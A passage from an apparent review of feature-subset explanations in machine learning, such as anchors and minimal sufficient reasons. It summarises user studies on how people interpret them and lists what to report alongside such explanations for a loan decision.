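| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Hase and Bansal found that anchors had no clear effect on how well people predicted the model, but their study was too small to rule out a useful one. On the income data, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −4 to +14 points. The combined explanation did not clearly help either, which is a reason for caution about showing users several explanations at once. They also found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly predicted the model better, so the ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation helped.

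The two studies can be reconciled because an anchor supports a prediction only when its conditions hold. Students who could abstain used the anchor in those cases and skipped many of the others, while students who had to answer every case got little help from it when its conditions didn't hold.

In one counterfactual test, the model had rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the anchor was that single word. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The anchor no longer applied, so it gave no information about the new prediction, which was negative. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this case were correct. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones.

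Dorsch and Moll (2024) are more optimistic in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*. They argue that people can use anchors easily because "if these conditions hold, the prediction follows" is a familiar form of reasoning. But a common error is to assume that the prediction must be different when the conditions don't hold. In the loan model, 24 possible applicants lack feature 1, feature 2 or both, and the lender still approves eight of them.

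### Recognizing an object from part of a picture

In *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) ran a pilot study using photographs of seven everyday objects. They used LIME to select the image regions that supported a neural network's label, and volunteers marked the regions they considered most relevant to their own label. Schuessler and Weiß also called these regions anchors, but they did not test whether the regions preserved the classifier's decision with a stated probability. Of the 20 researchers who viewed the cut-out regions, 15 returned the questionnaire.

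Participants identified the object from 76% of the cut-outs that explained a correct label and 19% of those that explained a wrong one. Small parts of an image can therefore be enough for people to recognize an object. But participants did not have to predict the network's behaviour on other images, so the result does not show that they understood the network.

Participants rated their trust in regions chosen by people at 3.83 out of 5 on average, 28% higher than the 2.99 they gave regions chosen by LIME. The abstract gives this difference as 79%, but that figure matches the difference between correct and wrong labels. A more convincing feature subset is not necessarily more faithful to the model.

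The volunteers' explanations also showed that a subset, being a list of regions, cannot convey how an object's parts are arranged. One volunteer who mistook a bottle opener for a key circled almost the whole object, because what mattered was the arrangement of its parts.

### How people fill the gaps

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) directly examined what people infer when an explanation leaves information out. It tested importance weights, counterfactuals and curves that show how the score changes with one feature, but not feature subsets. Nine people without machine learning training looked at explanations of a decision about a credit card limit. They usually read the displayed information correctly. When a question went beyond that information, they seldom noticed and instead filled the gap with an assumption about how the explanation worked.

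The result for counterfactuals is the most relevant to feature subsets. Seven of the nine participants assumed that the smallest change that would alter the outcome involved the most important features. This assumption is wrong for the loan model, where features 1 and 3 are a smallest set whose loss reverses the approval, even though feature 2 has more weight than feature 3.

Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these errors, and some participants thought one explanation confirmed their misreading of another. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a conversational guide that checks whether the displayed explanation can answer a user's question. If it cannot, the guide explains why and then shows one that can.

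They tested the guide online with 316 participants, who saw either importance weights or curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note on its meaning. A second group could also ask a chatbot, which described what the explanation could not show. The third group used the full guide. All groups then answered ten questions about new applicants without help. The explanation did not contain the answer to six of them, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of these six that participants answered correctly.

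| Support before the test | Importance weights | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full guide | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants who used the full guide also did better on the questions that could be answered from the explanation, so the improvement was not simply a greater willingness to answer "cannot tell". But they spent about six minutes longer on the study than those who received only the note, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice. They still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

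People would probably misread feature subsets in similar ways, since a subset also leaves out most of what the model does. Nobody has yet shown this with the same design, and the guide might work better or worse for subsets.

### How long a subset should be

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) calls it a "widely held belief" that smaller subsets are easier to interpret. The times in the anchors study support this belief, although anchors differed from LIME's explanations in form as well as in the number of features. Wang and colleagues also found that relaxing the guarantee slightly can be enough to make subsets smaller.

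Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, object that minimal subsets are often too sparse to judge a model by. A classifier has to assign some class even to a blank image, so a strange decision about a nearly empty input does not show that the model is bad. In one of their examples, the classifier labeled an empty document as about cars, so a program that deleted words as long as the class stayed the same explained one decision with no words. *When Stability Meets Sufficiency* (2024), a later version of the paper, repeats the objection.

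Their alternative is a series of explanations that starts with the full input and shrinks in small steps without changing the class. In the loan model, the series could be all five features, then {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2}. The lowest scores for these sets are 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 1.5, so the user can see how much each step reduces the margin.

Luss and Dhurandhar tested this on 37 people with quantitative backgrounds. For each of ten handwritten digits, participants saw explanations from an accurate network and an inaccurate one and had to identify which network had made which prediction. They were right 58.9% of the time with the series, 43.5% with LIME and 41.1% with the minimal subset. They could also answer "cannot tell", so the scores below 50% do not mean they did worse than guessing.

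The series contained more information than the single subset, so the result shows that the extra information helped, not that the sequence itself did. Luss and Dhurandhar also studied a different task from Ribeiro and colleagues, so both groups could be right about their own task. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to apply a rule to new cases, where a short rule is convenient. Luss and Dhurandhar asked people to compare two models, where more evidence is useful.

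The objection also applies to the minimal subsets found by Luss and Dhurandhar's method, because it checks the class on only one input, in which the omitted pixels are blank. By contrast, the sufficient reasons that Ignatiev and colleagues found for handwritten digits contain too many pixels for anyone to read.

A long explanation can be a sign that the case is close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues show an income prediction made with a probability of only 57%, for which the anchor required nine conditions and applies to few other people. They suggest that importance weights may be more useful in such cases.

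### What to report with a subset

Most importantly, the user needs to be told the guarantee and its conditions. The user also needs the margin, the alternatives and the smallest changes that would reverse the decision. For the loan applicant with all five features, two possible explanations would come with the following information.

| Information | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Approval is certain | Approval is 81% likely |
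| Conditions | Any combination of the other features | Each other feature is a coin flip |
| Approval rate with no features fixed | 50% | 50% |
| Score, compared with her 5.5 | At least 1.5 | 2.0 on average, at least −1.5 |
| Alternatives | Four other minimal sufficient reasons | Feature 2 or 3 alone, 69% each |
| Smallest changes that lead to refusal | Losing 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | Losing 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 |

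If a program cannot list all the alternative subsets, the developer should tell users that others may exist and how the program chose this one. For a robust explanation, the developer should report the distance within which it holds and how that distance is measured. If a trained network selected the features, the developer should also report a test for encoding, which occurs when the choice of features itself reveals the decision.

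Dorsch and Moll recommend a similar combination of reasons, counterfactuals and the model's confidence. They base this on earlier studies in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its confidence and predicted more accurately when they also saw counterfactuals. None of those studies tested the whole combination with a feature subset.

Few applicants would read a table like this one. The results of Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the guarantee and its conditions first, and the rest if the applicant's questions require it. For example, if the applicant asks whether feature 3 mattered, the lender can answer that {1, 2} does not show whether it did, and that losing features 1 and 3 would have led to a refusal.
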